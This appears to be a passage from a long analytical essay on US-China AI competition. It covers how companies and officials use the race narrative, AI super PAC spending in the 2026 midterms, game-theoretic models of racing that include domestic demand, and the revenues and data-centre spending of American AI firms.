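OpenAI was already using the argument in 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, and no such project has come to light.

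It is harder to show that these arguments worked. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But the Pentagon might have bought the software without hearing these arguments.

The California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose it. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models. The warning about China may have added to the pressure on Newsom, but the veto alone doesn't show that it did.

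Chip sales are the clearest case of companies with opposed interests appealing to the same national goal. Anthropic and Nvidia both start from the premise that America must beat China. Anthropic concludes that America should withhold the chips China lacks, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while Nvidia concludes that America should sell its chips widely, which would also bring Nvidia more customers. President Biden's policy was close to Anthropic's view, and President Trump moved towards Nvidia's when he allowed H200 sales. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift partly to American technology businesses that had earned as much as they could under the chip controls and were looking abroad.

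People can use the race story to argue for either a sale or a ban, so it doesn't determine a policy. At least one of the two companies must be wrong about which policy would help America more. We can learn from their appeals to China what persuades officials in Washington, but not which company is right.

In their lobbying, the labs don't divide neatly into hawks and deregulators either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) compares what the companies told the White House as it prepared its AI Action Plan. Google and OpenAI used the competition with other countries to argue against separate state laws on AI. Anthropic asked for stronger government testing of powerful models, but it also wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that an energy shortage could drive American developers overseas.

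Legislators made the argument too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives linked unfettered AI development to American values and several senators then took up the theme. Some speakers also warned against copying China's regulations. China was thus used both as a rival that would overtake the United States if it regulated AI and as an example of what regulation leads to. The hearings can't show that the senators got the argument from industry, because fear of losing to China had been common in Washington since 2017.

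The story can also work against the companies that tell it. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that if AI is a matter of national security, the government has a reason to review and license American models. The paper calls Anthropic's position incoherent because worldwide AI governance would need the cooperation of China, which Anthropic wants to deprive of chips. That seems too harsh. A government might restrict chips to have something to offer in a negotiation, though the other side might not agree to negotiate.

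### The policy circle and its funder

The race story also came from outside the companies. Transformer traces Biden's chip controls partly to a circle of researchers and officials who thought AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. The circle included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who chaired a national commission on AI, and two research organisations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded both organisations and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Many of these people had no chips or models to sell, so commercial interests don't fully explain the race story.

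The article discloses that this foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's primary funder and also supports the centre where the writer is a resident journalist. This funding probably makes the article's criticism of the circle more credible, since the criticism is awkward for the funder. It is more of a reason for caution where the article criticises opponents of AI regulation, because people who worry about catastrophic risk tend to want more regulation. Abraham and colleagues also built their prisoner's dilemma model at RAND, but RAND's funding does not affect whether the algebra is right.

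### Election spending

By the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and their executives were spending heavily through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. The network supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It also says it will oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

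A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Sledge counts $21.3 million that the two networks spent for and against Bores in his Democratic primary, out of $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

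The networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the most they spent on a close race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Stan also reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, and that most of the Republicans either side backed lost.

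The industry got little for its spending, which weakens the claim that it controls American policy. The companies seem to have more influence over officials than over voters. They also spent much of the money fighting each other, so it would be a mistake to replace "the United States" in the two-country game with "the AI industry" as a single player.

### Who gains in China from pointing to America

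Abiri argues that something similar happens in Beijing. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the Party's main newspaper that AI was a commanding height in the competition between major powers. Gao has also led a large state-funded laboratory in Shenzhen, which could benefit from more spending on that competition. But it is only a guess that this motivated Gao, and nobody has published a Chinese equivalent of the intelligence official's remark about OpenAI.

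The best example of a policy change is China's 2023 rules for generative AI. The draft required blanket licensing, but the final version dropped that requirement while keeping security assessments and rules on political content. The internet regulator issued the draft alone, and six other bodies, including the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, joined it in issuing the final version. This suggests that officials responsible for growth won concessions from officials responsible for control. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient approach may give its firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But the officials may have wanted growth for its own sake, and the change doesn't show that they prevailed by citing competition with America.

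Chinese companies have conflicting interests over chips, much as Anthropic and Nvidia do. Huawei gains when Beijing keeps Nvidia's chips out, while AI labs that need more computing power lose. The risk that Washington will cut off supply again is a strong argument for Huawei's side, and Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to protect its own chipmakers. Lobbying by chipmakers and a government decision to become self-reliant would explain that restriction equally well.

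Local governments in China have their own reasons to build data centres. When Beijing makes AI a national priority, cities and provinces compete for companies, funding and credit for meeting targets. The underused data centres that Kendra Schaefer described are one result. Officials under pressure to meet a target have a reason to build whether or not they believe that China is racing America.

Guarascio and Reljic, economists at Sapienza University of Rome, say that large technology companies and the military depend on each other in both the US and China. The evidence for China is much thinner, though. Abiri acknowledges that it is more circumstantial, because China has no open hearings or public lobbying submissions like those in Washington. China may have less lobbying of this kind, or the lobbying may take place where outsiders can't see it.

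### Claims that serve the speaker

A claim can be useful to the person making it and still be true. Nvidia's wish to sell chips does not affect whether selling them would slow Huawei. The parts of the race story should be checked separately, because some have been more accurate than others. Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project seems to have been false, but warnings that Chinese companies would become serious competitors were right, as Kimi K3's results in July 2026 showed.

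Chinese executives with no reason to help Anthropic also support its premise that China is short of chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours export controls, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. They may have other motives for saying so, such as persuading Beijing to allow imports, but the shortage is hard to doubt. The weakest part of the story is still the claim that Beijing is racing to AGI to dominate the world.

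Ó hÉigeartaigh calls that part a "dangerous fiction" because believing it could make it true. If Washington believes that China is racing, it speeds up and tries to hold China back. Chinese leaders see this, conclude that America is seeking dominance and start to race. The American plan that opens with a race for "global dominance" came out in July 2025, a few days before an AI conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that a Chinese participant there said the plan made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. In Putnam's terms, the plan had made China's win-set smaller. This is only one remark at one conference, but it fits the mechanism described above.

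Talk of a race can be self-fulfilling only in a trust dilemma. In the high-risk version of the RAND example, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 64% chance that its rival will too. If American talk of a race lowered Beijing's estimate from 70% to 60%, China would switch from restraint to racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would race whatever it expected America to do, and in chicken, believing that America was certain to race would give China a reason to hold back. People who warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy are therefore assuming that China would hold back if it could count on America to do the same.

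The prophecy hasn't come true so far: Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, but by 2026 Beijing had not funded a race to AGI. The policies that came with the talk, however, have probably made China a more determined competitor. Phenomenal World argues that Biden's chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as contained it.

### Racing without a foreign rival

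Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the actual race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. The RAND model shows why such a race needs no foreign rival. If two American companies replace the two countries and the invented numbers stay the same, accelerating against a careful rival is worth 16 to a company before subtracting the harm from the added risk. Suppose that harm reduces society's payoff by 25. A country that bore all of it would be in a trust dilemma, but a company bears only part of it, because most victims of an AI disaster would be neither its shareholders nor its staff. If each company's share is 10, each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma.

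More competitors can make this worse, as they did among the hostile development teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Role-playing games have produced similar behaviour. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which people play governments and AI companies. The companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Companies then tended to side with their own governments, and cooperation usually required a government to step in. The evidence comes from the recollections of three people who ran the sessions and had designed the game to resemble a race, so it is better evidence of how a race between companies can turn into one between countries than of how likely either race is.

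Governments inside one country can behave this way too. According to Harvard Law School's event description *Move Fast, Break Things* (2026), American states once competed for technology companies with tax breaks, subsidies and deregulation, each hoping to become the next Silicon Valley.

Unlike countries, American companies have a government above them that could require all of them to slow down, so that none would fall behind by being careful. A company that wants to slow down but would lose its place by doing so alone should welcome such a rule, and Amodei's appeal to the whole industry in September 2026 fits this pattern. The usual objection is that China would carry on. China's progress can therefore prolong the American race without having caused it, because it gives Washington a reason not to stop the companies. If China gave up AI, the companies would still compete with each other,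 but Johnson would need a different argument against a moratorium.

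## How demand at home changes the incentive to speed up

Customers at home could keep a country building AI at full speed even if its rival stopped. That depends on how much sales drive research and on whether the reward for speed outweighs the added risk.

### How sales pull research

Economists call the idea that expected sales drive invention "demand-pull". Schmookler's *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge as Determinants* (1962) tested it on American railroads, against the rival view that new technology follows more or less automatically from existing knowledge. Over about a century, railroad patents rose and fell with investment in railroads and with the price of railroad shares, a rough measure of expected profit. Share prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912, and all three declined as cars and trucks took the traffic. Patents usually changed direction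 one to three years after investment. Much of that delay was patent office processing time, so invention and investment moved roughly together, and waves of invention probably did not cause the waves of investment.

Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated Schmookler's comparison of industries, using patents from 443 large American companies. An industry's investment explained about 54% of the variation in how many equipment inventions were meant for it. Schmookler had found 85% to 92%, but in a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set of industries. The link was much weaker for new materials. Scientific opportunity also mattered. Demand seems to better explain which industries inventions are meant for than which industries produce them.

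These are correlations, and an industry may attract investment because good inventions are on the way. Drug research allows a cleaner test, because an ageing population changes the demand for drugs for reasons unrelated to chemistry. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used such changes in the United States. In the working-paper version, a 1% larger potential market for a type of drug brought 4% to 6% more new drugs, including generic copies. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, by Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, counted only new chemical entities and found an increase of about 0.25%.

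Larger markets may also encourage new products more than the science behind them. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the decade after Medicare Part D extended drug coverage for older Americans. Large markets can attract important inventions as well as minor improvements, though. *Schemes of Practical Utility*, a study of America's great inventors from 1790 to 1865, found that important inventions also clustered where cheap transport had opened up trade.

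How much demand for AI speeds up progress towards AGI depends on whether customers pay for the same research that leads to AGI. The leading American labs sell the general models that they hope to develop into AGI, so demand for these models probably speeds up that progress. A hospital that buys a small model to read scans does much less to bring AGI closer.

### Why a large home market helps sales abroad

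Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If it costs a hypothetical $1 billion, a company with 100 million paying users needs $10 from each to cover it, and a company with 500 million needs $2. The larger company can charge less abroad or spend more on its next model. In 1980 the economist Paul Krugman built this into a formal theory of trade, in which countries tend to export the goods for which they have an unusually large market at home, a pattern economists call the home-market effect.

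The theory depends on some barrier between markets. If software crossed every border freely, a company in Iceland would have the same customers as one in California, and the size of its home market would not matter. But the barriers between the United States and China are high. OpenAI shuts out Chinese users, and Beijing reviews models before their public release. American and Chinese companies therefore each have much of their home market to themselves and compete with each other mainly in other countries. The effect of home market size is probably weaker for AI than for ordinary software, because an AI company also pays for computing every time a customer uses the model.

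### The RAND model with customers in it

In the repeated version of the RAND model, a country's interim return can depend on what both countries do. Suppose instead that it depends only on the country's own choice. A careful country earns *C* per round, and a country that accelerates earns *C* + *g*. The extra amount, *g*, is the domestic return to speed, which is different from the size of the home market. A country with many customers who are happy with last year's model has a large *C* and a small *g*.

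The table uses the riskier of the two earlier examples, with *A* at 100, *B* at 20, *x* at 0.3 and *c* at 25. Setting *p* to 0.9 gives nine rounds of interim returns on average. *C* is zero, which changes nothing because *C* would add the same amount to every outcome. These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not estimates.

| Outcome for a country | Expected payoff | If *g* = 0.5 | If *g* = 2 | If *g* = 4 |
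| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It accelerates alone | 51 + 9*g* | 55.5 | 69 | 87 |
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 35 + 9*g* | 39.5 | 53 | 71 |
| It stays at baseline alone | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| **Game** | | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |

A country does better to accelerate against an accelerating rival at any positive *g*, because 35 + 9*g* is more than 19. It does better to accelerate against a careful rival if 51 + 9*g* is more than 60, which is true when *g* is above 1. Both countries prefer a joint race to joint restraint if 35 + 9*g* is more than 60, which is true when *g* is above about 2.8. So the game is a trust dilemma when *g* is below 1, a prisoner's dilemma when it is between 1 and about 2.8, and deadlock when it is higher.

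In general, accelerating is the dominant strategy when

*g* > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [*c* − (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)]

and the game is deadlock when

*g* > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × *c*

The countries are in deadlock when each expects to earn more from speed before AGI arrives than it expects to lose from the added risk. The prize for coming first doesn't affect this condition, because each country has an even chance of winning whether both race or both hold back.

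Abraham and colleagues considered deadlock, a game in which a joint race is best for both countries. In their one-shot model, deadlock requires *c* to be negative, meaning that hurrying does good instead of harm, which they reasonably call implausible. If the payoffs include sales, deadlock is possible even when hurrying is dangerous and both governments know it.

Demand also makes a trust dilemma harder to escape. With *g* at 0.5, a country should hold back only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will too, up from 64% when speed brings no return. As *g* approaches 1, the required confidence approaches 100%.

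In this example, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain restraint up to a *g* of 2.6, which covers nearly the whole range in which the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. As before, this works only if each country notices a breach within one round. Above 2.8, the threat serves no purpose because both countries would rather race.

The further off AGI is, the smaller the *g* needed for deadlock. If *p* is 0.8, so that AGI is four rounds away on average, deadlock requires a *g* above 6.25. If *p* is 0.95, a *g* of 1.3 is enough. In this model, a government that expects AGI never to arrive has nothing to weigh against the sales, so any positive *g* puts it in deadlock. Officials who think of AI as ordinary industrial technology may therefore be harder to persuade to accept a joint slowdown than officials who believe in AGI and fear it.

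The model makes deadlock look too easy to reach because it assumes that the chance of AGI arriving in each round is the same whatever the two countries do. If a joint race brought AGI closer, it would shorten the period in which they earn *g*. Suppose a joint race lowered *p* from 0.9 to 0.8, while joint restraint kept it at 0.9. The extra earnings would then last four rounds instead of nine, and the threshold for deadlock would rise from 2.8 to 6.25.

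### Strong demand in only one country

If one country has a *g* of 4 and the other a *g* of 0.5, the country with strong demand accelerates whatever its rival does. The country with weak demand would hold back if its rival did, but against a rival that accelerates, it gets 39.5 by accelerating and 19 by holding back. So both accelerate, and the country with strong demand gets 71. Only the country with weak demand would have preferred that both hold back, which would have given each country 60.

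If the United States is the country with strong demand, China races only because America does. Chinese calls for joint restraint would then be sincere, and Washington would reject them, citing China's speed as proof that stopping is too risky. If America slowed down, China would too, because its payoff is 60 from joint restraint and 55.5 from racing alone. Speaker Johnson's warning that a moratorium would make America lose its edge would then be wrong.

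If China is the country with strong demand, Johnson is right. The United States would prefer to hold back if China did, but China would keep going because its customers pay it to. If the United States slowed down, China's payoff would be 87 and the American payoff would be 19. "Race" would still be an odd word for China's behavior, because China would develop AI just as fast without a rival.

Both cases look the same from outside, and so do a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock with equal demand, and a trust dilemma in which trust has failed. A more informative question is how much of its effort each country would continue if the other stopped. The answer depends largely on who is paying for AI in each country and why.

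A deal is also possible when demand is unequal. Joint restraint lowers the payoff of the country with strong demand by 11 and raises the other's by 20.5, so the country with weak demand could compensate the other, perhaps with trade concessions. If each side could detect a breach within one round and would respond by racing permanently, compensation worth between about 13 and 19 would leave both better off keeping the deal than breaking it. Either government seems unlikely to openly pay the other to slow down, but a trade agreement could have the same effect less visibly.

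### Careful customers, subsidies and exports

Customers can also reward caution. A bank that loses money because a model made up a figure may switch to a more reliable supplier. Such switching lowers *g* and could make it negative. If *g* falls below about −1.8, a country does better to be careful even when its rival accelerates, so restraint doesn't require trust or a treaty. Abraham and colleagues note a related limitation of their model, which is that minor accidents could set off a public backlash that stalls development and shrinks the first-mover advantage.

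But customers punish only the harms they notice, and mostly the ones they suffer themselves. An AI catastrophe would harm many people who had never bought the product, and afterwards it might be too late for anyone to switch suppliers. Pressure from customers will probably make AI products more reliable, but I don't expect it to do much about the risks that *c* represents.

Weak demand at home directly slows a country down, but its government may try to offset this with subsidies. A subsidy raises a company's return from moving faster without raising the country's, because taxpayers cover the cost. A country that subsidises heavily can therefore appear to have a *g* of 4 even if its finance ministry would welcome a reason to stop.

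Firms with too few customers at home may also look for them abroad. This differs from the home-market effect, in which strong sales at home make a company competitive elsewhere. Either way, some of the foreign customers would otherwise have bought from the rival country. Suppose *g* is 4 and half of it comes from such customers. If both countries accelerate, each loses as much of this business to the other as it gains, which leaves each with an extra 2 per round. A joint race is then worth 53 instead of 71. That is less than the 60 from joint restraint, so the deadlock turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Competition for the same foreign customers therefore counteracts the push towards deadlock from demand at home.

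Companies can also be in deadlock when their country is not. With *g* at 2, a country that bears the full cost of 25 prefers joint restraint, by 60 to 53. A company that earned the same returns but bore only 10 of the cost would get 68 from a joint race, so it would lobby against a slowdown that was good for its country. The heads of several American AI companies supported a slowdown in September 2026, which is some evidence that they don't think they are in deadlock.

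### When the government is the customer

A government can increase the reward for developing AI quickly by buying AI. The best causal evidence that such purchases steer AI development comes from the 2010s and concerns Chinese facial recognition, an earlier kind of AI than today's large language models.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, matched 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms with government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with the software the firms registered with the industry ministry. Police contracts often came with access to surveillance video, which firms could use to train their algorithms. The study compared firms before and after their first police contract. It also compared contracts from places with many surveillance cameras per person, which offered a lot of data, with contracts from places with few.

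Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-poor ones, a 20% increase on their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 52%. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before their contracts, and the result held after Beraja and colleagues accounted for the size of the contract, the wealth of the area and the firm's local political ties. The likely explanation is that a firm can use the same data and algorithms for a police force and a retail chain.

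Both groups had a police customer, so the comparison measures the value of the data, not the sale. The total effect of winning a contract is probably larger, but it is harder to separate from the growth successful firms would have had anyway. The product counts are also rough, because a program sorted the software by intended customer with about 72% accuracy.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, examined why the police were buying by combining the contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. To check that unrest was the cause, the study used local weather, which makes protests more or less likely on days when there is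 unrest elsewhere in the country. The effect estimated this way was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Firms that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest released about 10 more products over the next two years, an increase of 49%. About half of these were commercial. The difference was also about 10 products when these firms were compared with firms that won other government contracts in places with similar unrest, but it fell to about four after adjusting for the size of the firm and the contract. In one version of the adjusted estimate, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain.

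The same firms were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with other government contracts. This result fits the idea that sales at home can lead to sales abroad, but it is based on only 176 export deals and tests the effect of a particular customer, not of a large home market.

Neither study shows that government buying expanded Chinese AI as a whole. *AI-tocracy* found no sign that facial-recognition firms without contracts were harmed, but it could not check whether the boom drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI. In a 2021 version of the procurement study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman warned that a surveillance state's demand could distort innovation and crowd out other uses of resources. The results may also apply poorly to language models, which learn mostly from text and benefit less from street video.

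Chinese police bought more AI after protests in their own areas. The part of this increase that came from the weather's effect on protests cannot have been a response to American companies. In Richardson's equation, this buying belongs in the constant term, which does not depend on what the rival does.

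## Demand for AI in the United States

The customers in those Chinese studies were police forces. In the United States, the leading AI companies earn most of their money from other businesses and from individuals who pay for a chatbot, so demand depends largely on whether AI is worth its price at work.

### Who pays, and how much

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because it published a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges, which rise with the amount of work customers give the models, and 21% came from subscriptions.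 The profile also attributes 74% of the past year's revenue to about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in that year, and the rest to some 40 million smaller customers.

*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think much of this usage was distillation. If Chinese labs are among those customers, they are paying for a small part of Anthropic's growth.

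OpenAI sells to far more individuals. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in December 2026, and advertising brought in about 6% of the company's revenue, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). This annualised figure, or run rate, is partly a forecast. Run rates usually extend revenue from a recent period to 12 months, but OpenAI's combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

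Anthropic said its annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month (钛媒体, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026). Part of the gap between the two companies comes from accounting. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Anthropic's model Claude, and Amazon keeps $20. A company that reports gross revenue counts $100, and one that reports net revenue counts $80. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Futurum Group) points out that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which inflates its headline figures compared with those of companies that report net.

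In September OpenAI's run rate appeared to be close to $70 billion. The following month Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion, because the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full. Anthropic also counts those sales in full, and its run rate in September was about $71 billion, so the two companies' customers were spending about the same amount. Anthropic has since pulled ahead.

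The two latest figures add up to about $130 billion a year. That total mixes two accounting methods and includes foreign customers, so it overstates what Americans pay these two companies. It also leaves out other companies' AI sales, including Google's.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are growing too. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft both reported strong cloud growth in October. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, links this growth to AI. Amazon expects its cloud business, AWS, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double it. But adding cloud companies' revenue to the labs' revenue would count some money twice, because the labs spend much of what they earn renting computers from them.

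The federal government is probably a minor customer by comparison. The Pentagon's 2024 budget request for AI, $1.8 billion, equals about ten days of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. Palantir's military contracts are worth up to $10 billion in total, less than Anthropic sold in that quarter. The Pentagon figure is two years old and excludes civilian agencies, so it doesn't show the federal share of AI sales in 2026. But even ten times that amount would be about a seventh of the two labs' combined run rate. Military orders may matter a great deal to Palantir but explain little of the size of the American build-out.

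### From salaries to data centres

High salaries are one reason American companies might pay so much for AI. If a programmer costs an employer $200,000 a year and a coding tool saves a tenth of the programmer's time, the tool is worth up to $20,000 a year to that employer. It is worth only up to $5,000 to an employer who pays a programmer $50,000. Running the model costs about the same in both cases, so an expensive model may have more buyers where salaries are high.

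Large software budgets also support demand for AI. A company that subscribes to accounting and sales software can add an AI subscription without changing how it buys software. Ben Bajarin, a technology analyst whom Fried quotes, estimates that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. Anthropic's annualized revenue is about 5% of that.

The sales figures fit this account. Futurum Group attributes Anthropic's growth in early 2026 mainly to business customers and to its programming tool, Claude Code. Programmers are among the better-paid office workers. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but these companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Their spending could grow a lot if AI can do work that companies now pay people to do. The low share could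 also mean that most large companies have found only modest uses for AI so far.

The labs turn this demand into orders for computing power, and the cloud companies build data centres to supply it. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) tracks the four companies with the most capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Early in 2026, they were expected to spend about $650 billion that year. By October, the estimate had risen to $720–740 billion.

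| Company | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |

Some of this spending has little to do with AI. For example, AWS accounted for only about two-thirds of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter. The companies also build data centres outside the United States.

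The $730 billion of spending buys servers and other assets that last for several years, so comparing it with $130 billion of sales doesn't show that the build-out is a bubble. Google said that about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last from seven to 40 years. If all four companies split their spending this way and a data centre lasts 20 years on average, depreciation on the assets they buy in 2026 will be about $92 billion a year. Electricity and staff will add to that cost. Anthropic alone was paying for computing at a rate of about $39 billion a year in the third quarter, though not all of that went to these four companies.

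Current demand could therefore support a good part of what the companies are building in 2026. But Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would add roughly another $126 billion a year in depreciation. The companies are planning that spending for customers they don't yet have.

### Sales, hopes and money that goes round in a circle

An AI company's spending commitments can far exceed its contracted sales. By November 2026, Anthropic had promised to pay about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, while its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future purchases. About $70 billion of Anthropic's payments falls due in the first 12 months, which is less than its annual revenue run rate of $81 billion. After that, the payments due before 2031 average about $116 billion a year, so Anthropic's sales would have to grow by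 more than 40% to cover them.

Investors are betting that sales will grow much more. According to Landymore, Anthropic's share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That is about 19 times its run rate.

Investors fund some of the demand for computing power. Suppose Google invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on Google's cloud. Google's cloud sales then rise by $10 billion, although no outside customer has bought anything. Such deals are possible because the same companies invest in labs and sell them computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do both with Anthropic, and also compete with it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their online marketplaces, but those sales are not circular in themselves, since the buyers are mostly other businesses.

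AI labs differ in whether their customers cover their costs. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so its customers were in effect paying its computing bills. OpenAI, by contrast, had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts discussed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft, one of its main shareholders, more than it received from all its customers. It expects to use up another $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027.

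Real customers support more of the American build-out than sceptics of circular deals suggest, but OpenAI's part of it still depends heavily on investors' patience. Those investors are betting on future sales, and they could stop investing if they lost confidence in American demand, even if China was catching up quickly.

### What a better model is worth

Customers don't seem content with last year's models. If they were, sales could be high even if *g*, the extra return from speed, were low. But Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them as new releases change which is best for a task. Several early testers disliked OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, and by the end of the month OpenAI's run rate was about 20% below what the company had expected, a shortfall of about $12 billion a year. The model was only part of the cause,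 but a company that could avoid even half of such a loss would have a strong reason to hurry.

The country gains less from speed than the company does. Some of the customers who were unimpressed by GPT-6.2 presumably went to Anthropic or Google, which costs OpenAI money but leaves total American sales unchanged. If $9 billion of a $12 billion gain was taken from other American labs, the country's *g* would be only $3 billion. The labs can therefore have a strong reason to race each other even when the country gains little from it.

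Some American customers can also use Chinese models. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and American firms such as Fireworks sell access to Kimi K3. If every American lab slowed down and Chinese labs did not, some American customers would eventually switch to Chinese models. Chinese labs therefore put commercial pressure on American ones, whatever the Chinese government's goals are.

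### What executives tell investors

On their October 2026 earnings calls with investors, executives mostly explained their spending by pointing to customers. Amazon said that businesses that invest in AI also buy more of its ordinary cloud services. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the moment a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said the company could afford its plans. Meta said its AI system, Muse, was expensive to run but would become profitable as running costs fell and revenue grew. Google said that most of its spending supported its investments in AI, which does not explain why it is making those investments.

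The remarks Fitzgerald quotes from these three companies don't mention China. Fitzgerald also counts each company's mentions of superintelligence and finds none by Amazon or Google. This is modest evidence about motives, because Fitzgerald chose the remarks and counted only one word. A proper test would classify every reason the companies gave for investing, across several years of calls and filings, with separate categories for customers, American competitors and China. It would also check whether the mix of reasons changed after major Chinese releases.

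Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because executives tailor their reasons to their audience. They have reason to emphasize customers to investors and China to officials in Washington, whom technology companies have often lobbied about China. The remarks to investors deserve more weight, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, while a lobbyist who exaggerates a foreign threat runs little risk. Executives may still leave out a motive that would worry shareholders, such as a wish to build superintelligence whether or not it is profitable.

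Domestic competition is probably a stronger motive than these remarks suggest. Customers are willing to switch labs, so each lab has good reason to fear falling behind. This fits Chan's view that the labs are racing each other.

### Slower growth, scarce money and unwilling neighbours

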